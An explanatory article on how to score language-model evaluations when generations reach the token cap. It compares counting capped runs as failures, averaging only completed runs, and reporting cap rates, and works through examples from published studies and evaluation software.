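# Scoring AI generations that never finish: worst-case bounds, completed-only averages and imputation

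## Why a generation that reaches the token cap has no score

An evaluation gives a language model a set of tasks, grades each response and reports the average grade. The grade may record whether a mathematical answer is right, or whether the model complied with a dangerous request. Every evaluation also sets a token cap, the largest number of tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) that the model may produce in one generation. Most generations end before the cap. The software cuts off the rest, often in the middle of a calculation, before the model has given a final answer.

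Before taking an average, the evaluator must decide how to handle a record that has no grade. Some evaluators count it as zero and others drop it. An evaluator can also fill in the missing grade with a statistical model, or report a range instead of a single number. These treatments can give very different averages from the same records, and the evaluator cannot tell from the records alone which average is right.

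### How a generation stops

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the software appends it to the text. The vocabulary includes an end token, which appears only at the end of a finished text, and the generation is over when the decoding rule picks it. The end token is chosen from the model's predictions in the same way as any other token. The token cap is a separate counter that halts the process after a set number of tokens, regardless of what the model has written.

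The software records which of the two happened. In OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, the field is called "finish_reason". Its value is "stop" if the model reached a natural stopping point or a stop sequence supplied by the user, and "length" if it reached the maximum number of tokens specified in the request. Other values cover tool calls and content filters, so a response can lack a score for reasons unrelated to length. Some records do not show whether a text exactly as long as the cap ended there by itself.

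In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same competition problem several times with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The problem asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One run answered 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error when testing 97, moved on, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third tested small primes one after another and was still working on 43 when it reached the cap. The first two runs have scores, but the third has none because it never gave an answer.

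Sometimes a generation that reaches the cap contains no visible text. Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens before (and sometimes between) the parts of the answer that the user sees, and both count toward the same token cap. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the hidden part may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the total reaches the cap or fills the context window (the most text the model can handle at once), the response comes back with the status "incomplete", possibly before any visible output. The guide advises developers who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. In November 2024, a user who encountered something similar took it for a bug and wrote a forum post titled *O1-mini model output '' with finish_reason of length*. The log in the post lists 4,000 completion tokens and a finish reason of "length",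 and the user says the answer was an empty string. A grading script that reads only the text can't distinguish that response from one in which the model finished without giving an answer.

### Would it have ended anyway?

A generation that reaches the token cap would often have finished under a slightly higher cap, but this is not guaranteed. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that whether a model of the usual kind is certain to stop depends on the decoding rule.

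If the decoding rule draws each token from the model's full distribution, the text ends with probability 1, provided the network's internal state stays within fixed bounds, as common design choices ensure. The softmax, the standard final layer of a language model, gives every token a probability above zero, including the end token. With a bounded state, the end token's probability never falls below some constant ξ > 0. The chance that the text is still running after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. This bound puts no useful limit on when the text ends, because if ξ were one in a million, an average length of a million tokens would be consistent with it.

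Many decoding rules use only part of the model's distribution over tokens. Greedy decoding takes the single most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and discards low-ranked continuations. Under any of these rules, a token with positive probability in the model can have no chance of being selected. If the end token stays outside the candidate set at every step, the text never ends. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last. The network gives endless text probability zero but produces it with probability 1 under a truncated decoding rule.

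This existence proof uses a network built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. In the paper's experiments, Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia text and let them generate up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, about 12% of continuations from the simpler network and about 1.5% from a more capable type had not ended by then. Under full sampling, all of them had. With GPT-2, an early transformer model, 37.91% of continuations reached the limit under greedy decoding, but the researchers had set that limit at only 500 tokens to fit their hardware's memory. The GPT-2 figure surely includes texts that were merely long as well as endless ones.

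These are old, small models, and greedy decoding is the harshest case. Truncated rules are still in everyday use, but they can be much milder. Jiang and colleagues, for example, sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, which excludes the end token far less often than greedy decoding does. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning that endless text is possible than as an estimate of how common it is in current evaluations.

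It is hard to tell from a finite run whether a generation would ever end. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) define the non-termination ratio as the limit, as L grows without bound, of the probability that a text exceeds L tokens. Nobody can run a model for ever, so they measure the share of texts that exceed some large L. They also propose a replacement for the final layer that forces an ending. It keeps the end token's probability at or above 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ at step t, for a small constant ε. This floor rises towards 1, so the end token must eventually enter any candidate set. An earlier design by Welleck and colleagues also forced an ending, but it made the end token's probability rise at every step. That fits language badly, because a text that continues past a full stop should be less likely to end at the next word than it was at the full stop.

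Both designs come with a proof that every text ends, but a model with such a proof can still hit a short cap most of the time. When Choi and colleagues fitted the earlier design to GPT-2 with ε = 0.00001 and used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2, 73% of continuations ran past 1,000 tokens. With that ε, the floor is about 1% after 1,000 tokens and does not pass one half until roughly 69,000. Choi and colleagues say that 1,000 tokens is too few to tell whether the continuations would end, and that something like 100,000 is needed.

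The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between a generation that reached the cap and one that would never end. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-terminating" for any response that exhausts a budget of 8,000 tokens. Across the six models tested with the paper's method, between 0.4% and about 6% of responses did so, and some of those may have been a paragraph away from an answer. Rerunning the same cases with a larger cap would identify some of the slow ones. The rest would stay in doubt, although repeating text strongly suggests that a generation would not end. It seems best to keep "non-terminating" for generations that did not end at any cap tried.

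### The term that nobody observes

Some notation makes the difficulty exact. For each planned generation, let R = 1 if it ended before the cap and R = 0 if the cap stopped it. Let Y be its eventual outcome: the score, between 0 and 1, that it receives once it has ended, or would have received had the software let it run to its end. Write P for a probability and E for an average. Then

- π = P(R = 0) is the cap rate, the share of planned generations that the cap stopped;
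- μ1 = E[Y | R = 1] is the average score of the generations that ended, or completed-case mean;
- μ0 = E[Y | R = 0] is the average eventual score of the capped ones.

The evaluator wants θ = E[Y], the average eventual score over all planned generations. Every generation either ended or met the cap, so the overall average is the average of the two groups, each weighted by its share:

θ = P(R = 1) · E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0) · E[Y | R = 0]

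θ = (1 − π)μ1 + πμ0

We can calculate π from the records just by counting, and μ1 just by grading the completed generations. The records contain no information about μ0, because a record with R = 0 has no Y.

Take a model, call it Model A, with 200 generations. Of these, 150 end and 120 of the 150 are correct, while the remaining 50 meet the cap. So π = 50/200 = 0.25 and μ1 = 120/150 = 0.8, and the identity becomes

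θ = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × μ0 = 0.6 + 0.25μ0.

An evaluator who counts capped runs as wrong reports 120 out of 200, or 60%, while one who drops them reports 120 out of 150, or 80%. Using 60% as an estimate of θ means assuming that μ0 is 0. Using 80% means assuming that μ0 is 0.8, so that 40 of the 50 capped runs would have come out right.

The records alone cannot determine θ. If 10 of the 50 capped runs would have gone on to a correct answer, θ is 65%, and if 30 would have, it is 75%. The evaluator's file is the same in both cases, with 120 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 50 entries marked "length", so no procedure that uses only this file can return the right θ in both. Without further assumptions, the data only confine θ to an interval. A larger sample under the same cap does not help either, because 20,000 generations would give very precise estimates of π and μ1 but still contain no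 observation of μ0.

How much this matters depends on π, which varies widely between models even under identical conditions. Jiang and colleagues collected 13,870 responses from each of ten model configurations on the same mathematics questions, with the same cap of 4,096 tokens. For Qwen2.5 14B, only 23 responses reached the cap, so the missing term has little effect. For Qwen3.5 9B, 1,350 did, close to 10%. That configuration gave only 285 wrong answers, so responses of unknown correctness outnumbered known errors by nearly five to one.

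### Two ways of being undefined

The identity assumes that every generation has a Y, which is reasonable for a slow generation. The run that was still testing 43 would presumably have finished eventually. It might have reached 97, the eleventh prime after 43, or made a mistake before then, as the other run did. Either way, it has a score that nobody observed.

An endless generation, unlike a slow one, has no final answer to grade, even with a larger budget, so its Y does not exist. The evaluator can still assign a value, for instance zero on the ground that a user would never get an answer, but that is a decision about what θ should mean, and no measurement can show it to be correct. Since a single cap cannot reliably separate slow generations from endless ones, the evaluator does not know how many of Model A's 50 capped runs have a Y to estimate and how many need such a decision.

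There is a quantity that avoids both problems. The within-cap outcome is whether the model delivered a scorable result of a given kind, such as a correct answer, before the cap. It has a value for every generation:

| What happened | Correct answer within the cap? | Eventual outcome Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ended, correct | Yes | 1 |
| Ended, wrong | No | 0 |
| Capped, slow | No | Exists, but nobody saw it |
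| Capped, endless | No | Does not exist |

For correct answers, its average is (1 − π)μ1, which does not depend on μ0. For Model A that is exactly 60%, with no missing values. Jiang and colleagues base their statistical model on similar quantities, the probabilities that a response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished by a given number of tokens. They treat a response at the cap as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest, and they make predictions only for budgets up to the limit they observed.

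The within-cap outcome measures the model and the cap together, so raising the cap may raise the number with no change in the model. This is the right outcome to measure if users will face the same cap. If the question is what the model can do when it has room to finish, the 60% does not measure that, and the quantity to estimate is again μ0.

### Why the score is missing

Getting θ from a single run of the evaluation requires an assumption about how the capped generations compare with the completed ones. Statisticians sort such assumptions into three kinds, whose names are easy to confuse.

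Scores are *missing completely at random* when the loss is unrelated to both the task and the score. Suppose a power failure had cut off 50 of Model A's 200 runs, and the software had assigned runs to machines at random. The lost runs would then be a random sample of all 200, so μ0 would equal μ1 apart from chance, and dropping them would only make the sample smaller. Token caps seldom work like this, because a cap selects runs by length, and length is usually related to the task.

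Under *missing at random*, which despite its name is a weaker condition, the loss may depend on features that the evaluator has recorded, but among cases with the same features the missing and observed scores have the same distribution. Suppose that the tasks are a mixture of short sums and long proofs, and that proofs meet the cap much more often. If the capped proofs would have scored just like the completed proofs, and the capped sums like the completed sums, the condition holds. In symbols, with X for the recorded features,

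E[Y | R = 0, X] = E[Y | R = 1, X].

The plain average over completed generations is then misleading because it under-represents proofs, but an evaluator who knows each task's type can correct for that.

Scores are *missing not at random* when the missing scores would differ from the observed ones even among cases with the same recorded features. Suppose that, on repeated attempts at the same proof, Model A finishes quickly when it finds the right idea and runs long when it does not. Its capped attempts would then have been wrong more often than its completed ones if they had been allowed to finish, and knowing the type of task does not remove this difference. Such capping is called informative. The difference could also go the other way, if the longest attempts were the careful ones.

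The records can sometimes rule out the first assumption. If proofs reach the cap four times as often as sums do, the loss of scores depends on the task. The records can't be used to distinguish the second assumption from the third, because that would require comparing completed scores with capped scores on the same kind of task, and the capped scores are missing. Recording more about each task can make the second assumption more believable but can't prove it. None of the three applies to a generation that would never have ended, since each compares scores and such a generation has none.

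## Counting unfinished generations as failures

An evaluator who counts every capped generation as a failure needs none of these assumptions. The argument is that a user who pays for at most 4,096 tokens and gets 4,096 tokens of unfinished arithmetic has received no answer, which is as easy to observe as a wrong answer. On this view, no data is missing, and the run scores zero because it did not deliver a correct answer within the budget.

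The resulting average estimates the within-cap outcome and keeps every planned generation in the denominator. To see why that matters, let T be the number of tokens after which a generation ends by itself, and let S(c) be the share of generations that end correctly under a cap of c. Then

S(c) = P(T ≤ c) × P(correct | T ≤ c).

The two factors are 1 − π and μ1, written for a particular cap. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the set of runs used to compute μ1 changes with the cap, because each increase admits new runs. μ1 can therefore rise or fall as the cap increases, while S(c) can never fall, since a run that has already ended correctly stays correct.

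Generations cut off at the token limit seldom contain an answer that the grader missed. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a small Qwen model limited to 1,024 tokens made 201 attempts with no final answer that the parser could read. An automated audit found that three of them stated a conclusion in notation the parser did not support. The other 198 had all reached the limit and contained only intermediate work, though some may have included hints of the answer.

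Extra tokens do not always let such runs finish either. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark with very long inputs, gave reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens, but many still ran out before answering on some tasks. One Qwen model used up its allowance while tracking swapped cups one swap at a time. The paper then tested budgets between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, found little change on recall tasks, and concluded that more thinking does not help.

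### Two questions from clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same choice when a patient stops taking a drug halfway through a trial. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, addresses it in E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH asks trial planners to define the estimand, a precise description of what they want to estimate, before they choose a method. The definition has to cover intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist.

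Under a *composite* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome, so a patient who stops taking a drug because of its toxicity counts as a treatment failure. Similarly, scoring unfinished generations as zero measures how often a capped model delivers a correct answer within that cap.

Under a *hypothetical* strategy, we estimate what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred. Here that is θ, how often the model would have been right if the cap had not stopped it. ICH insists that planners spell out the hypothetical scenario, and evaluators need to do the same. "Without the cap" might mean a cap eight times as high, no cap at all, or an instruction to stop thinking and answer now, and these can give three different numbers.

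The composite strategy has a particular advantage for generations that would never end. ICH notes that measurements after a patient's death do not exist, so analysts should not generally treat them as missing, and it suggests making death part of the outcome. An evaluator can likewise make the failure to end part of a generation's outcome, whereas the hypothetical question has no answer for such a generation.

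ICH lists three further strategies, which fit token caps less well. A treatment-policy strategy uses the eventual value regardless of the event, so the evaluator would have to let the run continue. A while-on-treatment strategy uses what happened before the event, so the evaluator would grade the partial work. A principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to cases where the event would not occur, such as problems a model would always finish.

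The best argument against zero-scoring also comes from this parallel. ICH treats administrative censoring, where observation ends because the trial ends, as missing data rather than an intercurrent event, and Jiang and colleagues classify capped responses the same way. The right classification depends on whether users will face the same cap. If they will, the composite strategy fits. If the evaluator chose the cap to save money and users will have a higher one, the cap resembles the closing date of a trial, and scoring capped runs as zero is like recording every patient still alive on that date as dead.

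### What evaluation software does by default

Many evaluators count unfinished generations as failures without explicitly choosing to, because their software does so by default. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, the component that scores generated text combines a filter, which extracts an answer, with one or more metrics, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers*. A text that breaks off early usually gives the filter nothing to extract, so it scores zero even without a rule about token caps. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* lists the output type, the number of worked examples, the prompt and the filter as things to check when a score looks wrong, but not the token cap.

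A user's post on Hugging Face, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, gives an example. The problem asked for an average typing speed. The inference code had a colon among its stop strings, so it cut the response off at "divide by 3:", just before the sum and the correct answer, 52. The response counted as wrong. A token cap at the same point would have had the same effect.

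Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more explicit rules. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* says that samples which hit a limit still get a score, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'". Those limits cover a whole task, which may involve many calls to the model, while a separate setting, max_tokens, caps a single generation. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, an empty response gets the reason "no_response" and contributes 0.0 to the default metrics. The label still lets an evaluator find these cases later. The default conversion in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* assigns zero to both "no answer" and "incorrect".

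Inspect also lets a scorer that cannot reach a verdict return an "unscored" result, which the software leaves out of the average and counts separately, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains. One line of code in a custom scorer can therefore switch an evaluation from counting capped runs as zero to dropping them, and a reader who sees only the headline accuracy would not know.

EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *lmms eval 0.7* covers a related case in lmms-eval, a program for testing models that take images and video. When an agent reaches its maximum number of steps without submitting an answer, the software returns a substitute result with an error label and the record of the steps so far. Version 0.7 also logs output and reasoning token counts for each sample, according to EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases*, so an evaluator can compare them with the cap. According to *lmms eval*, developers who adapted the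 program to Xiaomi's MiMo-VL models raised the cap to 32,768 tokens to leave room for reasoning, because the original tasks were designed for short, direct answers.

### The cap inside the score

The main objection to zero-scoring is that the choice of cap can decide which model looks better. Suppose Model B, which writes briefly, finishes all 200 of its runs and gets 130 right. It scores 65% against Model A's 60%. If 30 of Model A's 50 capped runs would have been right, a higher cap would raise Model A to 75% and leave Model B at 65%. Zero-scoring also gives the lowest estimate of θ that the records allow, which makes a model look safer when the evaluation counts harmful responses.

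Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) measured how much the cap can matter in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They gave four models 2,017 questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). They ran every question at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for 56,476 runs in all, and counted truncated answers as incorrect. They compared the top two models at each cap with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two got right.

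| Benchmark | Cap | First place | Second place | Significant lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes, p < 0.05 |
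| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

The abstract reports reversals on all three benchmarks at p < 0.01, but these comparisons don't fully support that for first place. On MATH-500, the same model holds every significant lead. GSM8K is the convincing case, though the largest swing there is below first place. With a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen-3 32B scored 7.7% and LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4%. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen scored 91.5% and LLaMA 77.6%. Qwen writes out its thinking before it answers, so it rarely reached an answer at the lower cap. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap stopped Qwen on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA.

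Depending on the model and benchmark, between 3.6% and 25.8% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher cap, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson mostly attribute to "overthinking". But the cap is an external counter that their prompts do not mention, so with greedy decoding, a run that ends by itself after 300 tokens should produce the same text under any cap above 300. The paper reports 1,193 pairs in which both runs ended by themselves and a right answer became a wrong one. A higher cap can hardly explain those changes. Variation between supposedly identical calls to hosted models seems likelier, especially as 712 of the pairs come from LLaMA-3 8B, which the researchers ran through three different providers. That variation is too small to explain the swing on GSM8K.

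These caps are also far below the allowance OpenAI recommends for its reasoning models, but the problem persists at higher caps. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares six models at caps from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the highest cap, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. How well a model held up under a tighter cap depended more on how few tokens it normally used than on how accurate it was when it had ample tokens.

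The token cap can also change the apparent speed of progress. UK AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length doubled every 67 to 91 days, but with 50 million it doubled every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. These caps apply to whole agent tasks rather than single generations, but the evaluator's choice of limit affects the result in the same way.

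Interrupting a model and demanding an answer can show whether a low score reflects wrong answers or unfinished ones. *ThinkBit* (2026) does this with compressed versions of a small Qwen model on MATH-500. When the models could think for up to 32,000 tokens without interruption, one of the paper's own versions scored 39.0% and a standard compressed version scored 27.8%. When the researchers stopped the thinking at 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer, the same two versions scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The 11-point lead came from finishing more often, so it isn't evidence of better mathematics. Scoring unfinished generations as zero was still appropriate, because a user who waits for the model to stop by itself would notice the difference.

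A forced answer is not the eventual outcome either, because the software cut the reasoning short. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) forced answers at 2,048 tokens. On one test, its own training method reached that cap in 41.9% of cases and the comparison method in 35.5%. The paper concluded that the comparison mixed answer quality with truncation rate, and reported it only descriptively.

### Reporting termination beside correctness

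Defenders of zero-scoring can accept all of this and publish the cap rate π next to the score S. If capped runs earn no credit, readers can then recover the mean score of the completed runs as S/(1 − π). For Model A, that is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, turn this into a reporting framework with two layers. The first records why the run stopped, how long it was, whether it gave an answer and whether the software could parse that answer. The evaluator fixes these entries before any grading. The second layer records whether the answer was correct, according to which grader, and which responses received a further check. Keeping the layers apart also separates hitting the cap from failing to give a usable answer, which the label "unfinished" tends to merge. A run can hit the cap after stating its answer, or end by itself without giving a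 usable one.

The framework was tested on 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek configurations, using 150 questions from the MATH benchmark and 150 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen outputs on MATH (10.9%) hit the limit without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 for DeepSeek (1.7%). The 95% interval for the difference is 5.2 to 13.7 percentage points. No ARC outputs hit the limit without a final answer. The prompts asked for the final answer on the last line, after the reasoning, so a response cut off one line early would count as having no answer.

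Yang and Hou also ran the DeepSeek questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and all five unfinished cases then produced an answer, three correct and two wrong. Counting all five as failures had therefore understated DeepSeek's score at the higher limit by one percentage point. They did not rerun the Qwen MATH questions at the higher limit, so the equivalent figure for those 49 outputs is unknown.

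The second layer was much less stable than the first. Under automatic matching rules, DeepSeek's accuracy on MATH was 7.9 points below Qwen's. Three language models then reviewed some of the rejected answers, accepting an answer only if all three agreed, and this put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead. The reviewers saw 70 DeepSeek outputs and only 24 from Qwen, so DeepSeek had more chances to gain, and Yang and Hou do not treat the reversal as a finding about the models. The counts of unfinished runs did not change because they do not depend on a grader.

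## Averaging only the generations that finished

The completed-case mean, μ1 (80% for Model A), is a natural choice when a measurement only makes sense for finished text. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) studied how nine language models handle Markdown, a plain-text format in which a line of three backticks opens a code block and a matching line closes it. They tested, among other things, whether each response closed every block it opened. A response cut off inside a code block fails this test because of the cap, even if the model would have closed the block. Entering a zero would wrongly record the response as free of the fault, because the headline measure is a failure rate. Lee and Kang therefore leave out every generation with the finish reason "length".

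Truncated text can also mislead a language model grader. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluated an AI dental hygiene coach, five models graded 400 responses, 35 of them truncated. All five marked the truncated responses down for following instructions poorly. But Granite-4.2-30B gave them almost the same average score for correctness as the complete ones (0.936 versus 0.935), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness (0.807 versus 0.781). This is a good reason not to send truncated text to a grader, but it doesn't settle whether to leave those responses out of the average, since the evaluator could still score them zero without grading them.

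The best argument for μ1 is that it measures the quality of the answers the model delivers. For some measures, the finished generations are the only sensible denominator. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models label legal documents, averages over all responses for some measures and only valid ones for others. Truncated responses stay in the denominator for accuracy and score zero. But when the study measures how often a model changes its label after the presentation changes, it counts only pairs with two valid labels, because a missing label is no evidence that the model changed its label or repeated a mistake.

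### The size of the bias

The completed-case mean is also an unbiased estimate of θ, the average eventual score, if capping is unrelated to the score. Otherwise its error follows from the identity for θ:

μ1 − θ = μ1 − (1 − π)μ1 − πμ0 = π(μ1 − μ0)

The error is the cap rate multiplied by the gap between the completed and the capped generations. Counting capped runs as failures has an error too, −πμ0. For Model A, with π = 0.25 and μ1 = 80%, the two compare as follows:

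| If the capped runs would have averaged (μ0) | θ is | Dropping them (80%) is off by | Counting them as failures (60%) is off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | −20 points |
| 40% | 70% | +10 points | −10 points |
| 0% | 60% | +20 points | 0 points |

Dropping the capped runs therefore gives an estimate closer to θ when μ0 is more than half of μ1, and counting them as failures gives a closer one when μ0 is less than half. An evaluator who thinks the capped runs would have done only somewhat worse than the completed ones has a reason to prefer μ1.

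A larger sample makes the estimate look more precise without reducing this error. With 20,000 planned runs instead of 200, the usual 95% confidence interval around Model A's 80% shrinks from about ±6.4 points to about ±0.6, even if θ is really 70%.

The mix of prompts alone can produce this error, as with the sums and proofs described earlier. Suppose half of Model A's 200 runs were sums and half were proofs. All 100 sums finished, 90 of them correctly, but only 50 proofs finished, 30 of them correctly. The completed-case mean is then 120 out of 150, or 80%, as before. If the capped proofs would have scored 60%, like the completed ones, θ is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The completed-case mean is five points too high because proofs make up half of the planned runs but only a third of the completed ones.

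This example also weakens a common defence of dropping unfinished generations, that a user can rerun them until they finish. If repeated attempts at a prompt are independent, that user would get 90% on sums and 60% on proofs, which again averages 75% with equal numbers of each.

Averaging only finished responses can drop far more from some models and languages than from others, as Lee and Kang's data show. They capped all nine models at 7,168 tokens because Gemma-2-9B's small context window allowed no more. The cap stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash on 503 of 4,179 prompts (12.0%), but it never stopped GPT-4o and stopped each of the other seven models at most 34 times. On the 2,160 prompts of the main experiment, Gemini hit the cap 12.3% of the time, ranging from 2.2% for Shell code to 26.1% for Go. With 180 prompts per language, that leaves 176 Shell responses and only 133 Go responses in Gemini's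 average. Lee and Kang explain that Gemini wrote two to three times as much as other models for the same prompts and sometimes repeated a single character until it hit the cap, so the dropped responses probably include both long responses that would have finished and endless ones.

Excluding unfinished responses has little effect on the main finding, that 38.0% of completed responses had the right content but broken block boundaries. Only 1.6% of responses in the main experiment hit the cap, so by the bias identity the pooled figure can be off by about one point at most. For Gemini alone, π, the share of responses that hit the cap, is nearly eight times as large.

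Researchers may exclude a model from the results if it hits the cap often enough. Lee and Kang also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but 19.2% of its responses hit the cap. They released its records but left it out of the main analysis because the remaining sample was no longer comparable with the others. The same objection applies less strongly to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they kept in the main analysis.

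### Why comparisons suffer more

To show how dropping unfinished generations can affect a ranking, we'll change Model B's record slightly from the one used earlier. From here on, 190 of its 200 generations finish, 133 of them correctly, and the other 10 reach the cap.

| | Ended | Correct | Capped | Capped runs dropped | Capped runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 120 | 50 | 80% | 60% |
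| Model B | 190 | 133 | 10 | 70% | 66.5% |

Model A leads by 10 points under one treatment and trails by 6.5 under the other. For a comparison of eventual scores, the error in A's lead is the difference between the two models' errors:

πA(μ1A − μ0A) − πB(μ1B − μ0B)

The errors cancel only if these two products are equal. If each model's capped runs would have scored half as well as its completed runs, dropping those runs raises Model A's average by 10 points and Model B's by 1.75, so A's true lead is 1.75 points instead of 10. A's average rises more mainly because A has five times as many capped runs.

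*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) guards against this by treating a comparison between a model with and without thinking as meaningful only if both produce readable answers at comparable rates. That is a sensible minimum, but even when the rates are equal, leaving out the unfinished generations can bias the two scores differently. Two models could each hit the cap on 20% of prompts, one because it was slowly getting the answer right and the other because it was stuck.

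Published results show the same kind of reversal. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six systems on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting birth charts. When empty or invalid answers counted as wrong, the top three were Kimi-K3 (75.56%), GLM-5.3 (75.08%) and Qwen3.8-Max (74.84%). Counting only valid answers, the scores calculated from their published figures are about 79.6% for Qwen, 79.5% for Kimi and 75.3% for GLM. GLM drops from a near tie to about four points behind because only 0.24% of its answers were invalid, compared with 4.98% for Kimi and 5.98% for Qwen.

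Some of those invalid answers may have had causes other than a token cap, but the effect on the average is the same. Across all six systems, 258 of the 306 invalid answers were to questions about interpreting a particular chart, and every system did worse on those than on questions about the rules. Dropping invalid answers therefore gave Kimi and Qwen an easier test than GLM. Li and Huang warn that valid-only scores depend on successful completion and should not replace the leaderboard.

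A second reversal appears in *GVS5H*, a programming study by Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026). They gave each of six models 100 hard problems five times, with a cap of 128,000 tokens, and published one score for all 500 runs and another for only the runs that produced code. When the models worked in a single call, Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% on all runs and 71.8% on runs with code. GPT-5.6-Luna never hit the cap and scored 70.4% both ways, so it ranks above Qwen3.8-27B on the first score and below it on the second.

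The second score only approximates a completed-case mean, because it averages the runs that contained code rather than the runs that finished. The cap stopped 150 of Qwen's runs, but only 35 runs contained no code, because the model had often written a full solution and then kept checking it until the tokens ran out. The score keeps those capped runs. It also drops some runs for reasons unrelated to length, since six of the nine runs without code from Claude Fable 5 were safety refusals. Gao and colleagues describe the rescoring as a bound on the effect of truncation, which is too strong. If all 35 of Qwen's empty runs had ended in correct programs, its score would have been 73.8%, two points above that bound.

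Gao and colleagues originally generated the Qwen runs with a cap of 250,000 tokens, then cut them back to 128,000. With the higher cap, the runs scored 70.0%. With the lower cap, dropping the runs without code gave a score 1.8 points higher than that, and counting them as failures gave a score 3.2 points lower. The higher cap puts Qwen just behind Luna, but the 95% intervals extend about five points either way, so none of these orderings is reliable.

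### Comparing only the prompts that both models finished

When two models are each averaged over the generations they finished, the averages usually cover different prompts. The evaluator can fix this by keeping only the prompts that both models finished, but this changes the planned test. If the test mixes sums and long proofs, and Model A runs out of tokens on the proofs, the shared prompts are mostly sums, and Model B gets little credit for being good at long proofs.

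Averaging only the generations that finished can noticeably change an estimate. *CleanScore* (2026) compares accuracy on public benchmark questions with accuracy on fresh versions of them. With a cap of 320 tokens, two Qwen models failed to finish on 40.7% and 29.8% of the school arithmetic questions. Keeping only questions with no truncated version moved one model's estimated difference from +0.015 to −0.008, while two other estimates barely changed. *CleanScore* concludes that only a rerun with a larger cap can resolve the uncertainty. It considers a rerun adequate if at most 1% of the questions still hit the cap.

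Dropping unfinished generations can raise the average score even if the remaining prompts are no easier. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, restricted a comparison to the 194 of 288 items where Qwen3-32B gave valid, complete responses both with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose from 37% to 54%, which the paper takes as confirmation that the invalid responses fell on harder items. But 37% of 288 and 54% of 194 both come to about 105 correct answers, so the 94 removed items had earned almost no credit. Removing them would raise the average even if they were no harder than the rest. To tell whether they were harder, we'd need to know how another model did on them.

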